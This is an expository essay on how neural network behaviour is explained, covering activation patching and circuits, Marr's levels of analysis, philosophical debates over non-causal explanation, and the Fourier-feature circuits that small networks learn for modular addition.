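# Non-causal and computational-level explanations of neural network behaviour

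## Circuits, training and Marr's three levels

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the general form of the function and a procedure for adjusting the weights on data. This often produces a network that performs well, but it leaves engineers without an explanation of how the network works. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, therefore distinguish the architecture, which programmers specify before training, from the structure that emerges during training. Researchers have tried to explain this learned structure in two rather different ways.

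One way to explain a neural network's behaviour is to search for the parts of the network that produce it, then change those parts to see whether the behaviour changes too. This is the usual method of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. The other way starts from the mathematics of the task, the symmetries of the data, the solution with the lowest training error, or the course that training takes. Many explanations of this second kind belong to what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, and some philosophers regard a number of them as non-causal, meaning that they do not explain by citing causes.

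### What training does

Write the network as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. In a simple and common design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the input is a list of numbers and each layer turns one list into the next:

$$x_{\ell+1} = \sigma(W_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Here $W_\ell$ is a table of weights, $b_\ell$ is a list of further weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function, often one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without $\sigma$, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear step. The lists of numbers between the input and the output are the network's activations. A list of 500 numbers is also a point, or vector, in a space of 500 dimensions, so one can ask whether the activations for different inputs lie, for example, on a line or around a circle.

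Training needs a measure of error. The loss is the number that training tries to make small, and it measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Peyré (2025), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard form, a sum over training examples $(x^i, y^i)$ of the mismatch between output and correct answer, together with the usual rule for reducing it, gradient descent:

$$E(\theta) = \sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x^i), y^i), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \tau \nabla E(\theta_t).$$

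The gradient $\nabla E$ measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so the rule moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a network with a single weight, $f(x) = wx$, might be trained on one example that pairs the input 2 with the answer 6, with squared error as the loss. At $w = 1$ the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is −16, and a step of size $\tau = 0.05$ moves $w$ to 1.8, where the loss is 5.76. Further steps move $w$ towards 3.

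With one weight there is one best answer, and gradient descent finds it. Peyré notes that the loss of a deep network, by contrast, is non-convex (roughly, its landscape can have many separate valleys) and that the theory of where descent ends up remains largely unresolved. Training also typically starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can end with different weights, and it makes sense to ask why a run ended where it did.

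A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a lot of text. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, while one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, prints samples from a small model at several points in its training on Shakespeare. After 200 steps of gradient descent, the model continued the prompt "to be or not" with near-random letters. After 2,400 steps it produced "to be some of you shall know", a passable imitation of Shakespeare. Even a model that matched the statistics of its text perfectly would have some loss, equal to the entropy of the text, because text is not fully predictable. Williamson derives that figure from the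 formula for the loss alone, without referring to what happens inside the model.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the whole sequence of vectors through a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to every vector. Attention comes first. To the vector at position $p$ it adds a weighted average of transformed vectors from the sequence,

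$$\sum_q M_{p,q}\, V x_q, \qquad M_{p,q} = \frac{e^{\langle Q x_p,\, K x_q\rangle}}{\sum_r e^{\langle Q x_p,\, K x_r\rangle}},$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of weights and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The positions that match best contribute most, and positions later than $p$ contribute nothing, since otherwise the model could read the token it has to predict. Each block runs several of these operations, called attention heads, side by side. An MLP then works on every position separately. Attention is thus the only route by which information travels from one position to another.

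### Testing a circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections in a trained network that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. The components may be attention heads, MLP layers or smaller units. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) formally define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, in which edges represent the flow of information.

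A proposed circuit is a hypothesis, which researchers test by intervention: they deliberately change one part of a system to see what else changes. The crudest intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. But an activation can carry several sorts of information at once, so ablation alone doesn't show which sort the behaviour depends on. If ablating a component stops a model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the component may have carried information about the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the fact that the sentence states a location.

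Activation patching is more selective. In the procedure that *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes, researchers run the model on a similar prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and save the activation of one component. They then run the model on the Colosseum prompt and replace that component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Features that the two prompts share cannot cause the shift.

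Heimersheim and Nanda also invent a circuit small enough to check by hand, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. An attention head copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both "Nobel" and "Peace". The corrupted prompt is two random words, such as "purple lamp". If the experimenter patches the head's corrupted output into the clean run, the neuron receives "purple" and "Peace", and "Prize" disappears. Corrupting the neuron has the same result, so both components are necessary. When the experimenter instead patches from the clean run into the corrupted one, restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head alone does not, because the neuron then receives "Nobel" and "lamp". Only the neuron is sufficient, so a researcher who ran only the restoring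 test would miss the head.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to fresh examples. Passing all these tests shows that a particular part of a particular network makes a causal difference to a particular output, on prompts like the ones tested. This is often hard to establish, but it is a narrower finding than the phrase "the circuit for" a task suggests.

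The circuit found by a search may not be the only one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a plain copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits differed in structure, though in all but the smallest model a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeated searches on words from the same frequency band also returned different circuits, so the structural differences need not mean that the models handle rare and common words by separate means. The search algorithm appears to choose from a set of interchangeable circuits.

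A component can also matter more than ablation suggests. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the usual head; in one study they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A measured effect is also specific to the conditions of the measurement. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether a head would contribute the same amount if an earlier head changed. When they tested this on one well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, the effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. The assumption of a constant contribution therefore held up well there, though they treat the result as exploratory.

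### Marr's levels

Marr faced a similar situation in the study of vision. Neuroscientists in the 1970s could record from single cells, but Marr complained that the recordings described what cells did without explaining it. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels of analysis, which he illustrated with a cash register.

The computational level says what problem a system solves and why its solution suits that problem. The register adds. Why does it add prices and not multiply them? Marr's answer is that shoppers already expect certain things of a bill:

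1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and adds nothing to the cost of something else.
2. The order of the goods does not affect the total.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect the total either.
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves the total at zero.

Marr holds that these four rules define addition and so make it the right operation for the job, but they also hold for clock arithmetic, where totals start again from zero on reaching a fixed number. A register that charged 20 dollars for 120 dollars' worth of goods could therefore satisfy all four. Ruling it out takes a further rule, such as that adding a priced item always raises the bill. This kind of argument still works with the extra rule, but its conclusion can be no more specific than its constraints.

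The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to solve the problem. A cash register may represent prices in Arabic numerals and add from the rightmost digit, carrying whenever a column exceeds 9. Roman numerals would require quite different steps. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. A child who adds column by column may follow the same algorithm as the register without its wires and transistors.

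The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, where he still distinguished four levels, gave the example of the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. A digital computer and a laser with photographic plates carry it out with different algorithms, but the theory of what they compute is the same. Marr thought the computational level was the most important and the most neglected. Studying feathers alone will not explain how birds fly, because the shape of a feather only makes sense once one understands aerodynamics.

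*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's three levels to language models. The computational level covers the training objective, next-token prediction, and the ideal solution to it. Researchers have an advantage here over those who study brains, because people wrote the objective down. The algorithmic level covers the model's representations and processes, which Ku and colleagues propose to infer largely from behaviour, as psychologists do. For example, when researchers had GPT-3 rate the similarity of musical tones, the ratings fell as the tones moved apart and rose again at the octave, a pattern that fits a helical representation of pitch better than a straight line. The implementation level covers artificial neurons, attention heads and circuits, and Ku and colleagues place activation patching at this level.

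That placement is debatable. "Copy the earlier word, then respond to the pair" is a list of steps, which sounds algorithmic, and Ku and colleagues say that the distinction between algorithm and implementation is blurred in neural networks. Patching seems to work across both levels, because it tests whether a particular part carries out a particular step.

### Four questions about one network

A cash register has a designer who knew about addition and chose it. A trained network does not, so showing that a solution suits the problem leaves open why the network has it. For the invented "Nobel Peace" model there are four things one might want to know:

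1. What does the network compute? (It gives "Prize" a high probability after "Nobel Peace".)
2. By which steps does it compute this?
3. Why does it have this solution and not another?
4. Why do other networks share the solution?

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) makes a similar division, using Aristotle's four causes to separate a network's architecture, its algorithm, the training that produced it and the task it solves. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) instead adapts the biologist Niko Tinbergen's questions about animal behaviour, which concern mechanism, development, function and evolution. Its version of the evolutionary question is about the incentives that shaped the dominant AI models, a quite different question from why separately trained networks arrive at the same solution.

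Circuit experiments were designed to find the steps a network takes to perform a task. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give the usual motive, which is that many algorithms can perform the same task, so success at the task does not reveal which one a network uses. Patching can rule out some of these algorithms. It is much less suited to explaining why the network has this solution, because every run uses the same finished weights. The experimenter compares what the network did with what it would have done if some activation had been different, and never with another network that training might have produced. To find out why training produced these weights, one has to look at the starting point, the data or the loss, and perhaps train again with one of them changed, which is an intervention on training rather than on a circuit.

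One should first check that other networks share the solution. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which separately trained networks learn the same algorithms or patterns of computation, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. Circuits and attention patterns that recur across models support the weak claim. Support for the strong claim comes mostly from measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

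Part of an explanation can sometimes be worked out without an experiment. Suppose the model predicts "Prize" after "Nobel Peace" but not after "Inner Peace". The two prompts begin with the same vector at the position of "Peace", and only attention can bring in information about the earlier word. At least one attention head must therefore do so, in this model and in every other transformer that tells the two phrases apart. Patching identifies which heads do it, but that at least one must follows from the architecture and the task. It is not obvious that this kind of argument identifies a cause.

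## How an explanation can work without citing causes

The argument that some attention head must carry "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" resembles a kind of explanation that philosophers of science usually illustrate with much simpler examples. In the standard example, a mother tries to share 23 whole strawberries equally among her three children and fails because 23 is not divisible by three. Her method of sharing them and the physics of the strawberries make no difference.

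Calling such an explanation non-causal is controversial, because philosophers had good reasons for tying explanation to causes. Carl Hempel held that we explain a fact by deducing it from laws and particular conditions. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, recall a famous counterexample. If a flagpole has height $h$ and the sun stands at angle $\theta$, we can deduce the length $l$ of its shadow from $\tan\theta = h/l$. We can also deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Light passes the pole before it reaches the ground, so the height affects the shadow and not the reverse, a difference the deduction does not capture. Similarly, a falling barometer lets us predict a storm but does not explain it (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Anyone who believes in non-causal explanation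 therefore has to say what separates it from mere deduction.

### Explanation by constraint

*What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) discusses a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. Lange argues that the mathematical explanation works by showing that her failure was more necessary than any causal law could make it. She would still have failed if gravity had been weaker, because 23 whole things cannot be divided into three equal groups. Lange later treated such cases as one kind of explanation by constraint, which shows that a fact had to hold whatever the causes were. The constraint need not be mathematical. For example, the conservation of energy follows from the requirement that the laws of physics be the same at all times.

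The bridges of Königsberg are a less trivial case. In 1735 the town had seven bridges joining four landmasses, and nobody had managed to cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. Leonhard Euler considered only how many bridges touched each landmass. A walker who passes through a landmass arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so each pass uses up two bridges. A landmass with an odd number of bridges must therefore be the start or end of the walk. Königsberg had four of these (one with five bridges and three with three), but a walk has only one start and one end. Building or demolishing any single bridge would have left two odd landmasses and made the walk possible.

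Lange accepts that such explanations mention causes. On most theories of causation, the number of strawberries was a cause of the mother's failure, since with 24 she would have succeeded. But for Lange, the number explains her failure because it helps make success mathematically impossible, not because it is a cause. Conversely, an explanation can be causal without citing a cause. A body keeps moving at a constant velocity because no force acts on it. An absent force is arguably not a cause, but the explanation still depends on what forces do. An explanation can also leave out detail and still be causal. Lange counts the explanation of why a square peg will not go through a round hole as causal, even if it doesn't mention molecules.

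The double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the weight of another, allows a direct comparison. It has at least four equilibrium positions, where it would stay if placed there at rest. One way to explain this is to write down its potential energy $U(\alpha, \beta)$ as a function of the two angles and solve for the points where the energy is stationary. For the simplest double pendulum, these are the four positions in which each rod points straight up or straight down. Lange calls this a causal explanation because the energy function describes the particular forces at work.

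The non-causal explanation starts from the fact that two angles fix the position, so that the possible positions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. For any smooth energy function on a torus, the numbers of minima, saddle points and maxima satisfy

$$N_{\min} - N_{\text{sad}} + N_{\max} = 0,$$

provided that all the stationary points are of these ordinary kinds. There must be at least one minimum and one maximum, hence at least two saddle points, hence at least four stationary points in all. The argument needs Newton's second law to connect stationary energy with equilibrium, but Lange regards that law as part of the framework within which any force would have to act.

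The same argument covers double pendulums with uneven weights or added springs, whose energy functions are quite different. Solving for the equilibria of two such pendulums separately would show that each has at least four, but would leave the agreement looking like a coincidence. Lange concludes that only the argument from the torus explains what the two have in common. A researcher who asks why separately trained networks share a solution wants an explanation of this kind, if there is one.

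### Optima and equilibria

Mathematics alone seldom explains why an organism has a particular feature. Some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, and one hypothesis is that prime periods help them avoid predators that also have periodic life cycles. A 12-year cicada would meet a 4-year predator at every emergence, while a 13-year cicada would meet it only once in 52 years. Bees build hexagonal cells, and Thomas Hales proved in 1999 that hexagons divide a flat area into equal regions with the least total wall. Philosophers have often presented both cases as mathematical explanations of biological facts.

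Lange disagrees, because each explanation relies on a history of natural selection. A narrower fact does have a purely mathematical explanation, for instance that bees who divide a flat comb into equal cells cannot use less wax than hexagons require. A proof that a solution is the best one does not explain why a system has that solution. Lange notes that in three dimensions honeycomb cells fall slightly short of the optimum, perhaps because a better shape would have put the bees at too great a disadvantage in other ways.

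In *Equilibrium Explanation* (1983), Elliott Sober discussed a case in which the argument includes how a population approaches equilibrium. Ronald Fisher had asked why so many species have about as many males as females. Every offspring has one father and one mother. Suppose that 40 males and 60 females together produce 120 offspring. The males then average three offspring each and the females two, so parents who have mostly sons will have more grandchildren, and any inherited tendency to have sons will spread. If males become the majority, parents of daughters gain the advantage. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, neither tendency has an advantage when the numbers are equal.

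Sober argued that the population would have ended up near an equal sex ratio from almost any starting ratio. He took a causal explanation to be one that traces the path the population actually took, and Fisher's argument explains the outcome without it. Like the argument from the torus, Fisher's argument covers many different histories at once. But it still depends on selection, which is a causal process. Lange counts an explanation as causal if it works by describing the world's causal relations, and by that broad standard Fisher's argument seems causal.

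Collin Rice made a stronger claim about optimality models in biology in *Moving Beyond Causes* (2015). He argued that many of them explain a trait by showing how the best available trait depends on trade-offs and constraints, without representing the process of selection. Angela Potochnik had defended optimality models on different grounds in *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality* (2007). She argued that for some questions they give the best explanation even when the genetics is known, because the genetic details would obscure what selection favoured. This was a reply to biologists who saw the models as stopgaps until the genetics became known. One can accept Potochnik's argument and still regard selection as the cause. Rice is right that the model can omit the causal process, but it is not clear that the explanation would still hold if no such process had existed.

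### What would have been different

James Woodward's account of causal explanation suggests a way to treat all these cases together. An explanation, as Woodward (1997) put it, should answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The period of a simple pendulum is roughly

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{l/g},$$

where $l$ is its length and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to swing back and forth. Shortening it to 25 centimetres would halve the time. In Woodward's account the change has to be an intervention, which means that it affects the period only by way of the length. This rules out explaining the length by the period, since nobody can change the period first and alter the length by doing so.

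In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (2018), Woodward explores several ways of loosening these requirements. One keeps the what-if questions but allows answers that do not describe interventions. Another allows generalisations that hold for mathematical or conceptual reasons. Alexander Reutlinger has defended a counterfactual theory that covers both causal and non-causal explanations. Reutlinger, Colyvan and Krzyżanowska describe this theory, which has several versions, as a prominent account of both.

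In *Explanatory Abstractions*, Jansson and Saatsi (2016) argue that the failure to share 23 strawberries equally among three people is explained entirely by how the outcome depends on the number of strawberries, since 21 or 24 would have worked. Suppose someone knows only that dividing 23 by three this way is mathematically impossible, and not which other numbers would work. It is doubtful that this person can explain the failure. Someone who also knows that 24 would work has a thin explanation, and someone who knows the general rule has a good one. All three know equally well that physics is irrelevant, so independence from physics cannot account for the difference. This is a persuasive argument against the view that necessity is sufficient for explanation, but it leaves open whether necessity contributes to explanation.

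Jansson and Saatsi also need to explain why the dependence runs one way. They argue that having 23 strawberries fixes the fact that three children cannot share them equally, but that fact does not fix the number, which could be 22 or 25. This argument works less well for the bridges, where their two variables are whether every landmass has an even number of bridges and whether a round tour is possible. In a connected network, each fixes the other. Jansson and Saatsi correctly say that evenness depends only on the bridges and not on whether anyone can tour them. But then the direction comes from what people can build and demolish, not from the equation between the two variables.

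### The demand for a mechanism

Mechanists hold that explaining a system's behaviour means showing how its parts, their activities and their organisation produce it. Circuit research has much the same aim. On this view, a model can fit the behaviour exactly without explaining it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the ideal gas law, which describes the expansion of heated gases but doesn't explain why they expand.

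David Kaplan and Carl Craver turned this into a requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). The variables of an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. One of their targets was a model of finger movements by Haken, Kelso and Bunz. People can wag their two index fingers slowly either in parallel or in mirror image, but as the tempo rises, parallel movement abruptly gives way to mirror movement. If $\phi$ is the difference in phase between the fingers, the model is

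$$\dot\phi = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi.$$

Parallel movement ($\phi = \pi$) is stable only while $b$ exceeds $a/4$. The ratio $b/a$ falls as the tempo rises, so parallel movement becomes unstable when the tempo is fast enough. The model predicts this switch well, but $a$ and $b$ don't represent any part of the nervous system. Kaplan and Craver therefore concluded that the equation describes the behaviour neuroscientists have to explain, but doesn't explain it.

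Mazviita Chirimuuta defended a different kind of explanation in *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations* (2014). In a computation called normalisation, a neuron's response equals its own input divided by a measure of the activity of the neurons around it:

$$R_i = \frac{D_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_j D_j^{\,n}},$$

where $D_i$ is the input to neuron $i$, and $\sigma$ and $n$ are constants. Neuroscientists have found this pattern in the olfactory system of flies and in the visual cortex of mammals, apparently with different biophysical mechanisms behind it. Describing any one mechanism would not explain why the computation is so widespread. Chirimuuta appealed to efficient coding, the idea that neurons carry as much information as their limited range of responses allows. Division by the surrounding activity keeps responses within that range when stimuli vary greatly in strength. Chirimuuta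 later argued that such explanations answer what-if questions without citing causes: one can work out how the best code would change if the inputs or the limits changed.

The relation between a code and its efficiency is certainly mathematical, like the relation between hexagons and the length of their walls, but why brains have efficient codes presumably involves evolution, development and learning. Lange's treatment of the honeycomb seems to apply here too. The mathematical explanation of why the code is efficient would be part of a causal explanation of why the brain uses it.

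If Kaplan and Craver are right, stating which function a system computes, as Marr's computational level does, might also only describe what the mechanism has to explain. Oron Shagrir and William Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* (2017), accept that the level specifies the phenomenon, but they stress that Marr also asked why the system computes this function. Marr proposed that early vision locates the places where smoothed light intensity changes most sharply. This is useful because such changes often occur at the edges of objects, which is a fact about the world outside the visual system. Frances Egan goes further, holding that specifying the mathematical function helps to explain how the system succeeds at its task in its normal surroundings, even before anyone has found the mechanism.

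Causal and non-causal explanations partly answer different questions. A visual system's mechanism explains how it detects edges, but not why sharp changes in intensity are worth detecting. The fact that they are worth detecting does not show that a given system detects them.

### Running the explanation backwards

Craver and Povich raise the flagpole problem against Lange. They argue that each of his explanations has a reversed version that uses the same mathematics but is not an explanation. For example, if Mary divided her strawberries equally among her three children, we can infer that she does not have 23 strawberries, because 23 is not divisible by three. If Marta walked across every bridge in Königsberg exactly once in some other year, we can infer that the town did not have its famous layout that year. These arguments provide excellent evidence for their conclusions, but Marta's walk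 does not explain the town's layout. The decisions of the people who governed the town explain it better.

Since the mathematics is the same in both directions, Craver and Povich conclude that natural facts, which need not be causal, must determine the direction of explanation. The masses of the grains explain the mass of a pile of sand because the grains compose the pile, although one can also calculate the mass of a single grain from the masses of the pile and the other grains. According to Craver and Povich, even the flagpole example could seem to be a mathematical explanation if one takes for granted the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the straight path of light, because only the trigonometry is then left to state.

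Lange replied in 2018 that the explaining facts must help to constitute the task or arrangement in question. One disputed case was a trefoil knot, which nobody can untie without cutting. In the reversed version, Terry's knot is not a trefoil because Terry untied it. Povich's *Rules to Infinity* (2024) quotes Lange's answer that untying a knot does not help to make it a trefoil or anything else. Similarly, someone who asks for salt and mentions that it is their favourite spice has not changed what counts as bringing salt.

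This separates good explanations from bad ones roughly where most people would. Povich objects that it leaves unclear what constitutes a task. If that depends on how the questioner understands the task, a questioner could include Terry's success in the description of the knot. If it does not, Lange needs objective facts about what is essential to a task, and these go beyond necessity. Necessity holds in both directions, because if nobody can untie a trefoil, then no knot that somebody untied was a trefoil. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that necessity alone explains, but it does not show that the missing ingredient is causal. In *Defending "Distinctively Mathematical" Scientific Explanations* (2025), Lange rejects another charge, that the account would turn every causal explanation involving mathematics into a mathematical one.

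### Three tests

These disagreements suggest three questions to ask of any explanation that someone calls non-causal.

An intervention can change some explanatory facts, such as the number of strawberries or bridges, but not others, such as the fact that 23 is not divisible by three. Most explanations combine both sorts, so it is best to consider each fact separately. If changing a fact would change the outcome, Woodward's original account arguably covers that part of the explanation, though Lange would still ask whether the fact explains by being a cause. If nothing could change the fact, asking what would happen if it were different means supposing something impossible. Povich (2021), in *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*, accepts such suppositions but admits that how natural facts depend on mathematical ones still needs clarifying.

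One can test whether the dependence runs only one way by swapping the explaining fact with the fact it explains, negating both, and checking whether the result is still an explanation. If it is just as good, the original may have been only a deduction. If it is clearly worse, the difference might come from the order of causes, the relation of parts to a whole, or the definition of the task.

Adding causal detail improves some explanations but not others. A record of how a mother handed out her strawberries would not help to explain why she failed to divide them evenly among her children, whereas a history of selection helps a great deal to explain why honeycombs are hexagonal. A small change in the question can change whether causal detail helps. Andersen argues in *Complements, Not Competitors* that causal and mathematical explanations complement each other once one states precisely what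 needs explaining. For example, the route that one walker took through Königsberg explains which bridge she missed, and Euler's argument explains why every other walker missed one too.

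## Why networks learn sine waves for modular addition

Addition modulo $p$ gives the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$, like addition on a clock with $p$ hours numbered 0 to $p-1$. Modulo 12, for example, $10+3=1$. Small networks trained on this task often convert the numbers into sine and cosine waves, although the training data contain only whole numbers. Researchers have explained this in three ways, using the algebra of the task, a proof about the best solution, and equations for the course of training.

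The usual network receives each number as a list of $p$ entries, all zero except for a 1 in that number's position. This format doesn't mark 3 as closer to 4 than to 90. The network returns a score, or logit, for every candidate answer $c$, and the highest-scoring candidate is its answer. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which are used to compute the loss.

### The circuit

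The best-known circuit for this task comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. The trained network represented each number $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, for five frequencies $k$. A pattern of weights or activations that varies as a sine or cosine wave across the inputs is a Fourier feature. The network combined these features so that its score for candidate $c$ was close to

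$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

With five fitted coefficients $\alpha_k$, this formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions for these frequencies (a sine and a cosine for each) from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

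This is strong evidence about how one network adds. It does not explain why the network uses sine waves, since a table of memorised answers would also have fitted the training pairs.

### Why waves suit the task

For a frequency $k$, place each number $x$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi kx/p$. Its coordinates are a cosine and a sine. Increasing $x$ by $s$ turns the point through $2\pi ks/p$, whatever $x$ was. Adding $b$ to $a$ is therefore a rotation. *From Approximation to Emergence* states this as a lemma about the complex wave $\chi_k(x) = e^{2\pi i kx/p}$:

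$$\chi_k(x+s) = \chi_k(s)\,\chi_k(x).$$

Only these waves and their multiples have this property. Suppose a shift by one step always multiplies $F$ by the same number $\omega$. Then $F(x) = \omega^x F(0)$. Since $p$ steps lead back to the start, $\omega^p = 1$, which leaves only the $p$ values $\omega = e^{2\pi i k/p}$.

Rotating back by a candidate answer $c$ and taking the cosine gives $c$ a score of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$. The score is 1 when $c$ is correct and, if $p$ is prime, less than 1 otherwise. With $p=5$ there are two different frequencies. The scores for $3+4$, which is 2 modulo 5, are as follows.

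| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| $k=2$ | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but a wrong answer scores as high as 0.309. Together, the two frequencies give the right answer a score of 2 and every wrong answer −0.5. For any odd prime $p$, all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies together give the right answer a score of $(p-1)/2$ and every wrong answer $-1/2$. For a wrong answer, the angles for $k = 0, 1, \dots, p-1$ are evenly spaced around the circle, so their cosines sum to zero. Leaving out $k=0$, whose cosine is 1, makes the sum −1. Since $k$ and $p-k$ have the same cosine, counting each pair once gives $-1/2$. Using several frequencies matters more as $p$ grows. Modulo 113, the right answer beats the highest-scoring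 wrong one by only 0.0015 with a single frequency, but by 56.5 with all 56.

This algebra holds whether or not any network uses it. It shows that waves would work, but other features would work too. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) considers all functions of $a+b$ whose average is zero, which form a space of $p-1$ dimensions. One can build this space from waves or equally well from functions that each pick out one value of the sum. A network whose neurons each detected a single sum would therefore have all the information it needs.

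### Clocks and pizzas

The algebra also leaves open how a network gets from separate waves in $a$ and $b$ to a wave in $a+b$. One way is to use the identity

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$

which requires multiplying a feature of $a$ by a feature of $b$. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock, and contrasted it with one they called the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle:

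$$\tfrac12\big(\cos wa + \cos wb,\; \sin wa + \sin wb\big) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The average contains the sum at half the angle. The network then doubles the angle with absolute values, using the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. This suits a network with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because $|x|$ is the ReLU of $x$ plus the ReLU of $-x$. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by listing the MLP's output for every input, whereas *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how the MLP doubles the angle by a form of numerical integration.

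The scores of a pizza have an extra factor:

$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

This makes a pizza unreliable when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network trained modulo 59, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

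"The Clock and the Pizza" found the pizza algorithm in a transformer whose attention was fixed to weight all positions equally, and the clock algorithm in one with ordinary attention. As attention strength increased between these extremes, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, passed the paper's test for circular embeddings. The test is strict because it requires the four directions in which the embeddings vary most to be almost pure waves, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail. Even so, networks tend to learn clean circles but do not always do so.

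Later work doubts that clocks and pizzas are really different. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, modelled the input to each first-layer neuron as

$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R).$$

If $\phi_L = \phi_R$ in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency together represent the pair $(a,b)$ as a point on a disc, just as in the pizza. If the two phases vary independently, the pairs form a torus. They found nearly the same disc in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. With both fixed and ordinary attention, most neurons responded most strongly when $a$ was close to $b$, as expected if the phases are equal. Only an MLP that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, produced a torus. They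 concluded that the clock does not occur naturally.

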